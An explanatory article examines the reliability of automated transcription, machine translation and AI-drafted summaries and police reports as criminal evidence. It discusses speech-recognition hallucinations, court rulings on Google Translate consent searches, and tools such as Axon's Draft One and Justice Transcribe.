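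One rehearsal cannot establish a general error rate. *Analysing the performance of automated transcription tools for covert audio recordings* (Harrington, Love and Wright, 2022) reports a test of twelve tools on another recording of the same kind. According to Loakes, the share of words that matched the correct transcript ranged from 13.9 to 70 percent. In one output, "chicken tikka masala" became "she can take".

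Newer systems still have this problem. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 25,893 recordings of Baltimore police radio, which is noisy, clipped and full of codes. The oldest, Whisper large-v2, had the lowest average WER, at 48.2 percent. Its successor, large-v3, averaged 60.1 percent. Qwen's 1.7-billion-parameter recognizer averaged 67.5 percent, although it averaged 5.76 percent on the leaderboard's short English clips and ranked above both versions of large-v3 there.

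Some of that gap arises because Molloy and colleagues average the WERs of individual recordings, so a wrong word in a three-word transmission counts heavily. They also didn't test the commercial systems that lead the leaderboard on long recordings, and police radio differs from audio recorded by a hidden microphone in a bag. But the reversed ranking matters to anyone choosing a product, since the system with the best public score was the worst of the three on this material. Whisper large-v2 also tended to leave out "10", "4" and "9", which make up common police codes, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A.

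Error rates rise gradually between the extremes of a quiet room and police radio. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two research recognizers on the same kind of read speech in different conditions. The WER was 7 to 8 percent on clean audio and 7 to 9 percent through a telephone codec, the compression that phone networks use. It was 12 to 18 percent with distance, echo, gaps of noise or distortion from excessive volume.

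### Text that nobody spoke

Unlike most substitutions, a hallucination does not start from a real sound. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues studied Whisper's transcripts of recordings from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that in their study about 1 percent of the transcripts contained unsupported text, and roughly 38 percent of those included something potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made hallucinations more likely.

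Hallucinations are easiest to study in recordings where nobody speaks, because any text the software produces is then a hallucination. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 301,317 such clips, including street noise, animals, machines and silence. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of them.

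Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35 percent of this text. The second comes from the captions of online videos, and a lawyer would notice it at once. Other phrases would be plausible in a criminal case. "I'm sorry" accounted for 0.77 percent, or more than 900 clips, and "oh my god" for 0.69 percent. A few outputs were obscene threats.

Real recordings often mix speech with long stretches of other sound, so Barański and colleagues also took 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech, leaving the speech itself as clear as before. They detected hallucinations or repeated text in 0.3 percent of the results with one second of added sound, 27.8 percent with 20 seconds, and 44.5 percent with 30 seconds. Most of the detected cases were loops, in which the software wrote the same words over and over, and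 these are easy to see. The half-minute bar video, with a few shouted words and a lot of traffic noise, has the same structure as these test files.

WER is a poor guide to this risk. Atwany and colleagues ran 1,000 clips from each of several collections through various systems and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to check whether each transcript contained a hallucination. The table gives their results for Whisper large-v3.

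| Material | WER | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Shouted and distant speech in homes | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The medical and Supreme Court recordings had almost the same word error rate, but hallucinations were more than three times as common in the Supreme Court recordings. When a speaker in one legal clip cited a paragraph and page number, another version of Whisper transcribed it as "How much is the tail?" Atwany and colleagues also found that hallucinations became more common as the audio became less like the audiobooks they used as a baseline.

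Their percentages are approximate. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge 60 percent of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, so even people differ about where a bad mishearing ends and a hallucination begins. Sayed and colleagues used a stricter definition and found very few hallucinations. They tested two recognizers unrelated to Whisper on 10,058 clips each. Using another AI model as judge, they confirmed one fluent fabrication by the first recognizer and ten by the second, and estimated from a sample that the second had made perhaps 36. One fabrication turned birds that "still look like a dinosaur" into a woman with things that look like "a diamond sword".

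Sayed and colleagues also disabled the last stage of each encoder, which cut the decoder off from usable information about the sound. The output became gibberish or endless repetition, and the judge model found no fluent fabrications in the 354 transcripts it examined from their experiments. Losing information about the sound is therefore not enough to produce a convincing false sentence. The design of the system also matters. Atwany and colleagues found that recognizers without a text-writing decoder hallucinated least in proportion to their other errors. A lawyer is better off with an obviously garbled transcript than with a fluent one that is equally wrong, but the two rank equally on WER.

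Developers can prevent most hallucinations on non-speech. When Barański and colleagues used a separate program to find the speech and discard everything else, detected hallucinations fell from about 21 percent of files to 0.2 percent. Removing noise with a neural enhancement program did not help. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered Whisper's internal calculations to steer them away from a pattern linked to hallucination. On clips without speech, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.3 percent to between 2.4 and 3.7 percent, depending on how often they applied the change.

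However, the software may reject real speech as noise. The less strict version of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method discarded between 0.4 and 10 percent of audiobook clips, depending on the version of Whisper and the difficulty of the clips. Audiobook readers speak clearly into good microphones. Whispered speech recorded from inside a bag is much more like noise, so a stricter filter would probably delete more of the speech that investigators most want. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest marking doubtful segments for a person to review instead of deleting them. This would also show where the speech was unclear, which these transcripts usually don't do.

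### Unequal errors and the wrong speaker

Error rates also differ between speakers, which an average doesn't show. Loakes cites a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five popular systems and found a WER of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. At those rates, a transcript of a call between a Black defendant and a white informant would have nearly twice as many errors per word in the defendant's speech. The systems have since improved, but a lower average error rate doesn't necessarily mean the gap has closed.

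Accent has similar effects. Harrington tested three commercial systems in 2023 and found more errors for speakers from West Yorkshire than for speakers of standard southern English. Most errors for the southern speakers were deletions, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were substitutions, so the Yorkshire speakers' transcripts were more likely to contain words they had not said. The usual explanation is that training data contains too little speech in some accents.

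Recognizers don't always do worse on accented speech. On clear recordings of accented speakers reading aloud, Sayed and colleagues' recognizers had WERs of 5.7 and 7.2 percent, no worse than on their other clean recordings, though the sentences were different. WER can also vary widely among speakers who share an accent. When Harrington and Hughes tested 99 speakers of the same variety of English in 2023, it ranged from 11.2 to 33 percent. Of the features they measured, only the speed of speech helped to predict it. A vendor's average WER, even for the right accent, is therefore a poor guide to the WER for one defendant.

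Harrington and colleagues list distance from the microphone and overlapping speech among the known causes of poor results. An officer's body camera is closer to the officer's mouth than to anyone else's, so the software may transcribe the officer's questions well but not the answers.

A transcript must also show who spoke. Software usually does this by cutting the recording into short stretches, computing a numerical description of the voice in each, and grouping the stretches that sound alike. It can fail when people interrupt each other, when two voices are similar, or when one person first whispers and then shouts. The ordinary WER does not count wrong speaker names as errors. If one man outside the bar shouted "Put it down" and the other "I'll kill you", a transcript with every word right but the two speakers swapped would have a WER of zero.

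In *AI vs. human transcription* (2026), Reid, Abeyta and colleagues compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 police body-camera videos, about 23 hours of footage from a large American department. They report that the software captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at telling speakers apart, especially when several people were involved. They conclude that such transcripts should not replace human ones where it matters who said what. Who said what nearly always matters in a criminal trial. Harrington and colleagues used one speaker at a time, so their 10 percent error rate does not include mistakes about who was speaking.

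### Where the errors are cheap

ASR is now very good on suitable recordings. In 2005 the best systems got 20 to 30 percent of words wrong. By November 25, 2026, according to Harrington and colleagues, the leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard had an average WER of about 4.4 percent, with around 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the best average in March was 7.32 percent. The best system for Spanish had a WER of 2.33 percent, but it was tested on people reading aloud. A clear police interview, with one microphone for each person, is much closer to these test conditions than the bar video is.

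Another use is searching recordings, for which Reid and colleagues consider AI transcripts suitable. An investigator with 500 hours of jail calls cannot listen to them all, but can search a rough transcript for a name and play the matching passages. A false match wastes a minute of listening. Missing a relevant call is more serious, and names are among the words that software often gets wrong, but without the transcript the investigator might never have heard that call.

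Researchers can estimate how often a word occurs across an archive even when the transcripts are bad. Suppose ASR finds the word "robbery" in 3 of every 100 radio calls. People then transcribe a random sample of the calls and find the word in 5 of every 100, while ASR found it in 2 of every 100 in the same sample. Adding the difference of 3 to the archive figure gives a corrected estimate of 6 per 100. Molloy and colleagues tested this method on 259 police keywords, with people transcribing a fifth of the Baltimore recordings. It gave statistically reliable estimates for 56.2 percent of the keywords, compared with 43.0 percent for ASR alone and 27.2 percent for the human sample alone.

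More than 40% of keywords still failed, and the method only corrects totals. It can show that the software missed about half of all mentions of a robbery, but not which calls contained the missed mentions.

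## How machine translation has fared as evidence

If a recording is in another language, a court also needs a translation, which software can produce from a transcript in seconds. Several American judges have examined machine translation closely, though in cases about traffic stops rather than recordings translated after the event. In each case, a police officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search a car, and the driver later argued that the language barrier made the consent invalid. The judge had to decide whether the app had preserved the meaning of a single question. The decision depended partly on how much of the exchange anyone could reconstruct.

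### How a model chooses between meanings

A translation model chooses each word by its probability, as a speech recognizer's decoder does, but works from a source sentence instead of sound. It has to choose a word even when the sentence doesn't contain enough information. "Can I search the car?" is clear to an English speaker at a traffic stop, because English uses "search" for going through a place and "search for" for trying to find a thing. Spanish usually uses two verbs. Larousse's entry for "search" gives *registrar* as the general translation when the verb has an object, and *buscar* for searching for something or somebody. *Buscar* can also describe going through a place if *en* ("in") comes before the place. *¿Puedo buscar en el auto?* therefore means "Can I look in the car?", while *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* literally means "Can I look for the car?"

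Suppose *buscar* is 20 times as common as *registrar* in translations of "search", because people mostly search for jobs, flights and lost keys. The missing "for" in the officer's sentence might favor *registrar* by 4 to 1, which leaves *buscar* ahead by 5 to 1. If the input also showed that a police officer was addressing a driver at the roadside, that might favor *registrar* by another 50 to 1 and put it ahead by 10 to 1. But an officer who types only the question provides none of this context, so the screen displays the *buscar* sentence without the odds or the alternative.

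Translation into English can also force a model to add a fact. In the bar video, one of the men might say *tenía un cuchillo*. This can mean "I had a knife", "he had a knife" or "she had a knife", because Spanish uses the same verb form for all three and usually leaves out the pronoun. English needs a subject, so a model that receives only that sentence must pick one, and may turn an accusation into a confession. A human translator faces the same choice, but can check the surrounding sentences or note that the subject is unclear.

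### One verb, two results

Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way to Obtain Search*, describes the stop behind *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a 2017 ruling by a federal court in Texas. A trooper asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. The driver opened the trunk, and the trooper found nothing. Shortly afterwards, the trooper used Google Translate to find a Spanish question, "¿Puedo buscar?", and asked it twice with the same kind of gesture. The driver answered "sí" both times, and the trooper found methamphetamine in a second search.

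The court upheld both searches. It treated the opened trunk as consent to the first, and held that the Spanish question was a valid request because a reasonable person would have understood it in context. Courts normally exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but they make an exception when an officer relied reasonably and in good faith on someone else's mistake. The Texas court thought this exception would apply even if *buscar* was not a "legally precise translation".

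The drugs came from the second search, so the opened trunk is only indirect evidence of consent to that search. It is still good evidence, because the driver had just responded correctly to a similar request. The trooper's Spanish question also had no grammatical object, so the driver could not have understood it as a request to look for the car.

A year later, Judge Carlos Murguia of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas reached the opposite result in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*. Highway patrol trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Cruz-Zamora at about three in the morning for a suspended registration. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting testified to typing "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointing from eyes to car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora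 replied "yeah, yeah, go". The search found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

The patrol car's camera recorded the answers, but nobody kept a record of the questions or the Spanish on the screen. At the hearing, the court had only Wolting's memory and Google Translate's output for the sentence Wolting remembered. Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, then turned that back into English as "Can I find the car". This reconstruction may not match the original translation, because Google changes its software and Wolting was unsure of the exact words.

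Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording for the transcript, said a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in that way. Sara Gardner counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Another apparent mistranslation had produced the question "Do you have a driver for the license?"

The recording also shows that before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish that something was in front of the car and that he was going to look for it, which suggests he may have taken *buscar* in its ordinary sense, "to look for". Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Murguia could not tell what question Cruz-Zamora was answering, or whether he was agreeing to a request or obeying what he took to be an order. The government had to prove that the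 consent was unequivocal, and it had not done so.

One piece of evidence points the other way. Wolting testified that Cruz-Zamora, who had just disclosed that there was $7,700 in the car, also told him not to steal his money. That is a strange thing to say to someone who is only going to look for a car. Murguia doesn't return to this remark in the analysis. It is fair evidence that Cruz-Zamora expected Wolting to go through the car, although a driver can expect a search without knowing that he may refuse it.

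### Can an officer rely on the app in good faith?

The Kansas prosecutors argued that any mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. Judge Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. He distinguished *Salas Antuna* because the Texas driver had opened the trunk after hearing the question in English, and because the Texas court had not examined how Google Translate works.

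Murguia relied heavily on the interpreters' testimony that the app offers only literal translations and can't take context into account. That was too simple even in 2018, because a neural translation model weighs each word against the rest of the sentence and so uses some context. But the app had no information about the stop. Murguia also wrote that Wolting had other options, although Wolting had testified to not knowing that a live translator was available.

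*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, offers a better argument for the same result. The US Supreme Court had applied the good-faith exception to an officer who relied on a wrong entry in a police database of arrest warrants. Police build such databases for officers to rely on, and the entries are usually right. By contrast, everyone knew that Google Translate gave only a rough translation, so a mistranslation was predictable. This argument weakens as the app improves, because relying on it becomes more reasonable. The prosecutors' comparison with a human interpreter also has a weakness, because an interpreter at the roadside can see that the driver is confused, rephrase the question, and later testify about what was asked.

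People with limited Spanish make the same mistake as the software. In *USA v. Pavel Leiva* (2016), an officer asked "Puedo buscar su coche?" without using an app. Three defense experts testified that this meant "May I look for your car?" or something close to it, but the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit still found that Leiva had consented. The question can reasonably be read as a request to search, because a driver standing next to the car has little reason to think the officer wants help finding it. This reasoning is strongest when the rest of the conversation has gone smoothly, which it had not in the Kansas case.

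### A correct word that nobody proved

The third ruling is *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), in which Chief Judge Matthew Brann of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania considered a February 2020 stop on Interstate 80. Corporal Mark Conrad spoke English into a phone, and Google Translate displayed the Spanish and read it aloud. Ramirez-Mendoza answered into the same phone. Because the app spoke, the video of the stop captured both sides of the translation, unlike the video in the Kansas case. The ruling can easily be misread as a finding that Google Translate got the word "search" wrong.

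Conrad said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" In the video, the app appeared to translate "search" as *registrar*. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded, and Conrad found a large package of fentanyl. Brann held that the government had not proved consent, partly because it had offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". An FBI linguist had translated the recording, but prosecutors did not call the linguist to testify, and Conrad, who didn't speak Spanish, could not vouch for the translation. Brann therefore declined to rely on the Spanish parts of the transcript.

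Any good dictionary would have supplied the missing proof. Besides Larousse's entry, SpanishDict gives *registrar* for inspecting a building or vehicle, and Britannica's *Translation and English learning* lists "to search, to examine" among its meanings, after "to register, to record". *Registrar* was a better choice than *buscar*, which the courts in *Salas Antuna* and *Leiva* had accepted. On this word, Ramirez-Mendoza won because of a gap in the government's proof rather than an error in the translation.

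But the app probably did make a different error, which a check limited to the word "search" would have missed. According to the linguist, its Spanish sentence meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." Conrad's English was already closer to a statement than a question, and only the final "okay?" showed that he wanted an answer. The app apparently translated that word as a description of the car's condition, so nothing in the Spanish indicated that Ramirez-Mendoza could refuse. Brann wrote that such a statement is more coercive than a request, and that the government would have lost even if the court had accepted the linguist's version.

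Ramirez-Mendoza testified that she understood something like "I like check the cars", and Brann believed her, even though she had given Conrad false identification at the stop. Her testimony fits the linguist's version well. It also suggests that she understood *registrar* as some kind of inspection, though not one of the inside of the car or her belongings.

The recording allowed Brann to judge the app on the whole conversation rather than on one sentence. The app had worked reasonably well overall, but it translated one answer as "My boyfriend is a trailer; he doesn't live there", when the boyfriend drove a truck, and another as "Because the one in New York goes Kentucky from fifth and leaves Texas". Some of these failures may have begun with the app's speech recognition, but either way they were a warning to Conrad. According to the linguist, a less obvious error turned a question about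 whether police had stopped Ramirez-Mendoza into one about whether she would "go by" them.

Brann called Google Translate "a useful tool with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and refused to infer that an app that was right most of the time had been right at the decisive moment. Consent can depend on one sentence, so an app's average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a particular driver agreed. The same reasoning applies to a recording in which one sentence matters.

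Ramirez-Mendoza still lost the motion. Brann found that Conrad had probable cause to search without consent, based on the false identification and signs such as a strong smell of air freshener, two phones and a car registered to someone else.

### What happens when nobody keeps the translation

*United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a more recent ruling by the federal appeal court for the Sixth Circuit, dealt with a missing translation very differently. During a stop in Kentucky, Trooper Ethan Whitlock typed questions into Google Translate and showed Ceja-Torres the Spanish. Ceja-Torres answered in English, and nodded when Whitlock asked to search the car. Whitlock testified that he had used direct language, and that other drivers he had used the app with were obviously confused when a translation failed. Ceja-Torres had shown no such confusion.

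On appeal, Ceja-Torres offered screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". Griffin called this a "hypothetical concern" because there was no evidence of a mistranslation at the stop, and reasoned that a driver asked for permission to "register" the car would have looked puzzled. The opinion doesn't give the Spanish word, but it was probably *registrar*, which means both "search" and "register". If so, the screenshots showed a correct translation, and both the defense and the court had the wrong meaning in mind. The supposed error in this Kentucky case would then be the same verb that went unproved in the Pennsylvania case. Back-translation can mislead in this way, since a good translation can look wrong when it is put back into English.

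The lack of a record of the questions counted against the government in Kansas, but in Kentucky it was the driver who was hurt by a lack of evidence, in that case of an error. The difference is partly procedural, because Murguia was finding the facts for the first time, while the Sixth Circuit could reverse only for clear error and had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the government. The Kansas recording was also full of confusion. Even so, it would be troubling if an officer's case became stronger because nobody saved the text on the screen, since a driver who did not understand a question would struggle to prove what it was.

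Officers can avoid the dispute more simply by having the driver read and sign an accurately translated consent form, which Brann described as the apparent "gold standard". Someone can check the form's wording once, before any officer uses it, and the court can check the same text years later, which is impossible with an unsaved screen. Conrad's department had such forms, but Conrad didn't consider using one. Forms can also be wrong. Brann cited a Tennessee case in which mistakes had made the Spanish nonsensical and the court found no consent, while Griffin cited an earlier Sixth Circuit decision that excused a wrong word for "search".

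### Translating covert recordings

A recorded conversation between suspects is harder to translate than a trooper's question. *Forensic transcription and translation*, by Lai and Elkanovich, draws on their experience in Australia, where Lai teaches interpreting and Elkanovich manages language services at the national criminal intelligence agency. Besides the usual problems of covert audio, the speakers may switch languages mid-conversation. The translator also can't ask the speakers what they meant, whereas a court interpreter can ask permission to have a witness clarify a remark.

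Many human translators work directly from foreign speech to English text without first writing down the foreign words. If an English line is wrong, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the translator misheard the recording or misunderstood it. When software transcribes before translating, an examiner can save the foreign-language transcript and check each step. Some programs, including Whisper, can also go straight from foreign speech to English, which leaves no foreign-language transcript to check.

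*Intercept evidence from foreign language communications* (2024) warns that a translation that stays too close to the form of the original, without explanatory notes, may be incomprehensible. Judges and jurors often expect a faithful translation to go word for word, which the paper calls a misconception. *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* shows that a literal translation can also be easy to understand but wrong. Departing from the original wording is also risky. In an example from Lai and Elkanovich, a speaker mentions "red and white buttons hidden under the bed". The translator should write "buttons", even if everyone in the investigation believes that they are drugs. Prosecutors can then argue that the word means drugs, and the defense can respond.

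If the translator writes "drugs" instead, the translator's inference appears in the transcript as the defendant's own words. Most jurors can't hear the difference, and American jury instructions for undisputed translations require them to accept the English. Courts are more alert to the problem when a witness interprets the words openly. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Glenn* in July 2025 that a trial judge was wrong to let a police officer testify as an expert on the meaning of text messages, most of which were not a proper subject for expert testimony. The dispute concerned common words and phrases. A translator who decodes slang in the transcript is interpreting meaning as that officer did, but the jury doesn't see the interpretation being made.

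Close work with the police makes this more likely. *Interpreting Intercepted Communication* describes interpreters in continuous exchange with investigators, who expect them to detect allusions and ambiguities. Knowing the case can help, since an outsider may not notice that "buttons" is slang, but it can also prime the interpreter to hear what they expect. Lai and Elkanovich point out how easily "a packet of gum in the car" could become "pack the gun in the car" when the listener already knows the case.

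Human translations are not a perfect standard for judging software. *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court* (Gilbert and Heydon, 2021) examined Vietnamese-to-English transcripts that prosecutors had used in drug trials in the Australian state of Victoria. It found frequent and significant errors, which were difficult to detect in court without an independent analyst fluent in both languages. An account published by NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters and translators, describes research on the same kind of trials, in which police experts based opinions on the mistranslated lines. These findings make a reasonable case for having a program produce a second translation, so that a bilingual expert can examine where the two differ, but they don't show that the program's translation would be better.

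### What newer models change

The translators in the Kansas and Pennsylvania cases date from 2017 and 2020, and even the Kentucky appeal began in 2023. Language models can now take a description of the situation along with the sentence. An officer could explain that a driver at a traffic stop must be free to refuse, and ask for a polite question in Mexican Spanish. An analyst could provide a whole conversation and ask the model to list every reading of *tenía un cuchillo* instead of choosing one. Without this kind of context, *buscar* was more probable than *registrar*.

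The same ability can do harm with covert recordings. If an analyst tells a model that the speakers are drug dealers, "drugs" becomes a more probable translation of the word for "buttons", just as "traffic stop" makes *registrar* more probable. A model given only the conversation doesn't have the police theory of the case, which is an advantage over an interpreter who works with the investigators every day. The amount of background supplied therefore affects the evidence, and the other side would need to see the instructions as well as the output.

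None of the judges in these cases assessed a current model or had an error rate for Google Translate, even for the version in dispute. They relied on individual sentences, the drivers' reactions and interpreters' opinions. A model that translates roadside Spanish perfectly might still fail on whispered slang or Vietnamese, so a result for one language or kind of speech may not hold for another.

The officers had little official guidance. Wolting's department had no rule against using Google Translate, and Lai and Elkanovich report that police and translators often have no guidelines for covert recordings, including on how much to tell a translator about the case. They propose national standards like those Australian courts already have for interpreters. For now, the most specific limits come from individual judges. Murguia would allow an app for basic facts but not for consent, and Brann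 would require some further check that the words were conveyed accurately.

Courts don't always require a certified translation before admitting speech in a foreign language. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2025) found no error in admitting a recording of an interrogation in Spanish, despite the objection that no licensed court interpreter had translated it at the time. The Spanish in that case was preserved and could be checked, unlike the Spanish on Wolting's screen.

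## What happens when transcripts feed summaries and official records

Police departments, probation services and some courts now use language models to turn transcripts into summaries, case notes or draft police reports. Someone who later needs to know what was said might read only that document.

### One error in four steps

Suppose an officer's body camera records a Spanish-speaking man at the scene of a killing. The man says *no lo maté*, "I didn't kill him", as a truck passes.

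1. Noise-removal software misclassifies the start of *lo* as traffic and suppresses it, which leaves a short silence after *no*.
2. The ASR system interprets the silence as a pause and writes *No, lo maté*.
3. Translation software renders this correctly as "No, I killed him."
4. A language model reduces twenty minutes of conversation to five sentences, one of which is "The man admitted killing the victim."

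Only the first program damaged anything. The other three did a reasonable job with the input they received.

The error becomes harder to detect at each step. A Spanish speaker who compared the cleaned audio with the source would hear that the pause was new. In the transcript, the error is a single comma. The translation gives only the meaning that the comma implies, and a reader who doesn't know Spanish has no reason to suspect another. The summary doesn't contain the man's words, and without time codes, a reader who doubted it wouldn't know which of the twenty minutes to replay. Comparing each document with the one before it would not help, because the summary agrees with the translation and the translation agrees with the transcript.

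A few misheard words can also change the apparent subject of a whole conversation. Harrington's *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts* describes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing drug quantities. An independent expert's transcript showed that they were discussing how much weight they could lift in the gym. People made that mistake, but a model summarizing the police version would have repeated it as a plain statement about a drug deal.

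### How the error rates combine

Suppose that cleaning preserves the meaning of a decisive sentence 98 percent of the time, transcription 95 percent, translation 95 percent and summarizing 97 percent. If the errors are independent, so that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the sentence passes through all four steps unharmed is:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

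About one such sentence in seven would therefore change its meaning at some step, even though each step fails at most one time in 20. If a case depended on ten such sentences, the chance that all ten kept their meaning would be about 22 percent.

The failures are probably not independent, because noise from one passing truck can cause failures at every step. They would affect 5 percent of sentences if they overlapped as much as possible, and 15 percent if they never overlapped. Overlap reduces the number of affected sentences but concentrates the errors in the noisiest passages, which are often the ones in dispute. A later step may also correct an earlier error, for example when a model infers from the rest of the conversation that the man was denying the killing.

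The total could also be higher than 15 percent. Developers often test a program on clean input, but each later program in a chain receives the output of the one before it. Software that accurately translates 95 percent of correct Spanish sentences may do much worse on garbled ones. The rates in this example are invented, and a court would need to know how often the whole chain fails on similar recordings.

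### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the program's manuals and the records of departments that use it (EFF, 2025). A variant of ChatGPT turns the recorded speech into a narrative. The program does not process the video, so a nod or a reach toward a pocket will be missing unless someone mentions it aloud. The draft contains bracketed gaps, which the officer can fill in or delete. The officer corrects the draft, signs a statement that it matches the officer's recollection, and pastes the text into the police report.

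The original draft disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

The comparison is weak because officers write their own drafts as witnesses, while Draft One generates its first version from the audio alone. If the final report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", nobody can tell from the records whether the officer saw the gesture or the software inferred it. EFF also asks whether the software would treat a suspect's repeated "yeah", meaning "I'm listening", as agreement or even a confession. Someone reading a transcript can decide what the word meant, but the software may have to choose one meaning when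 it writes a narrative report.

Axon's logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports, but the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because its reports carry a searchable disclosure. EFF campaigns against AI police reports, but its account of the missing drafts is based largely on Axon's own manuals and statements by its employees.

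The main argument for Draft One is that it saves time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes its use in Michigan, where departments are short of staff, and cites Axon's claim that it halves report-writing time. *Axon stories*, by Cushing, Masnick and Maass, reports that Axon's chief executive has suggested it could free up 25 percent of an officer's time. EFF found that some agencies reported no savings and others substantial benefits. A draft based on audio may also record a conversation more accurately than an officer remembers it at the end of a shift, which would be an advantage if someone checked the draft against the footage.

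Some errors are easy to catch. Cushing and colleagues mention an AI-written report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. An officer checking a report in a hurry is much less likely to notice that the AI has recorded a "yeah" as an admission.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, though they wrote in a memo that they hope such reports will become reliable. The district attorney of Santa Clara County, California, suggested only that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report.

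Two states had passed laws on AI-generated police reports by the end of 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated text and requires officers to certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy, according to EFF. California's SB 524, which the governor signed on October 10, 2025, goes further. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* says the disclosure must appear on every page. Departments must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which footage it processed, according to Kiowa County Press.

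A defense lawyer can learn from Utah's disclaimer that software wrote some of the report, but California's rule lets the lawyer see which parts the officer changed. The draft alone would not reveal a misheard word, so the link to the footage is as important as the draft. In July 2025 EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with the California bill. A California department can therefore use Draft One lawfully only if Axon or the department has found a way to save the first draft.

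### Justice Transcribe and its missing accuracy figures

The probation service of England and Wales uses a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, on a much larger scale. The Ministry of Justice developed it with the prison and probation service to transcribe and summarize meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that all probation officers received it in February and March 2026, after a pilot the previous year. The ministry is exploring using the tool in prisons, courts and policing.

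The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports more than 1.2 million summarized meetings between October 7, 2025, and July 29, 2026. It also estimates that Justice Transcribe saved about 200,000 hours, a figure based on an assumed saving of ten minutes per meeting, not on measurement. The ministry warns that the estimate does not account for differences in meeting length, how staff use the tool, or the quality of the summaries.

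A larger figure, 450,000 hours saved a year, is a forecast that the Ministry of Justice described in June as a modelled estimate and "not a measure of observed time saved". Saving that much time at ten minutes per meeting would require 2.7 million meetings a year.

Staff seem to like the tool. The Justice AI Unit, the ministry's AI team, reported that the pilot cut note-taking time by 75 percent and that staff rated the tool 4.5 out of 5. For the first time, one officer with ten appointments in a day finished every note before going home. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, chose the project for the first in a series of productivity case studies, and Scottish Legal News reports that staff also said their records had improved. An officer who isn't typing can pay more attention to the person in the room, and rushed notes at the end of a long day contain mistakes too.

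But Harrington and colleagues point out that the ministry reports no measure of the summaries' accuracy, and that staff may check only the summary and not the transcript beneath it. If one summary in 1,000 contained a harmful false statement, there would already be about 1,200 such summaries. The true rate could be far lower or higher. The same gap exists elsewhere. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review of AI in the justice system, which found that officials measure efficiency but not whether the tools help people with their legal problems.

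### Speech recognition in the courtroom

Courts have a stronger reason to adopt ASR when there would otherwise be no accessible record. In England and Wales, people have to apply for a transcript of a hearing and usually pay for it. In March 2026 the House of Commons debated a petition to make court and tribunal transcripts free (Hansard, 2026). Magistrates' courts, which hear most criminal cases, have not routinely recorded their hearings. A minister has promised to install audio equipment there and to explore AI as a faster and cheaper way to produce transcripts (Parallel Parliament, *Trials*, 2025).

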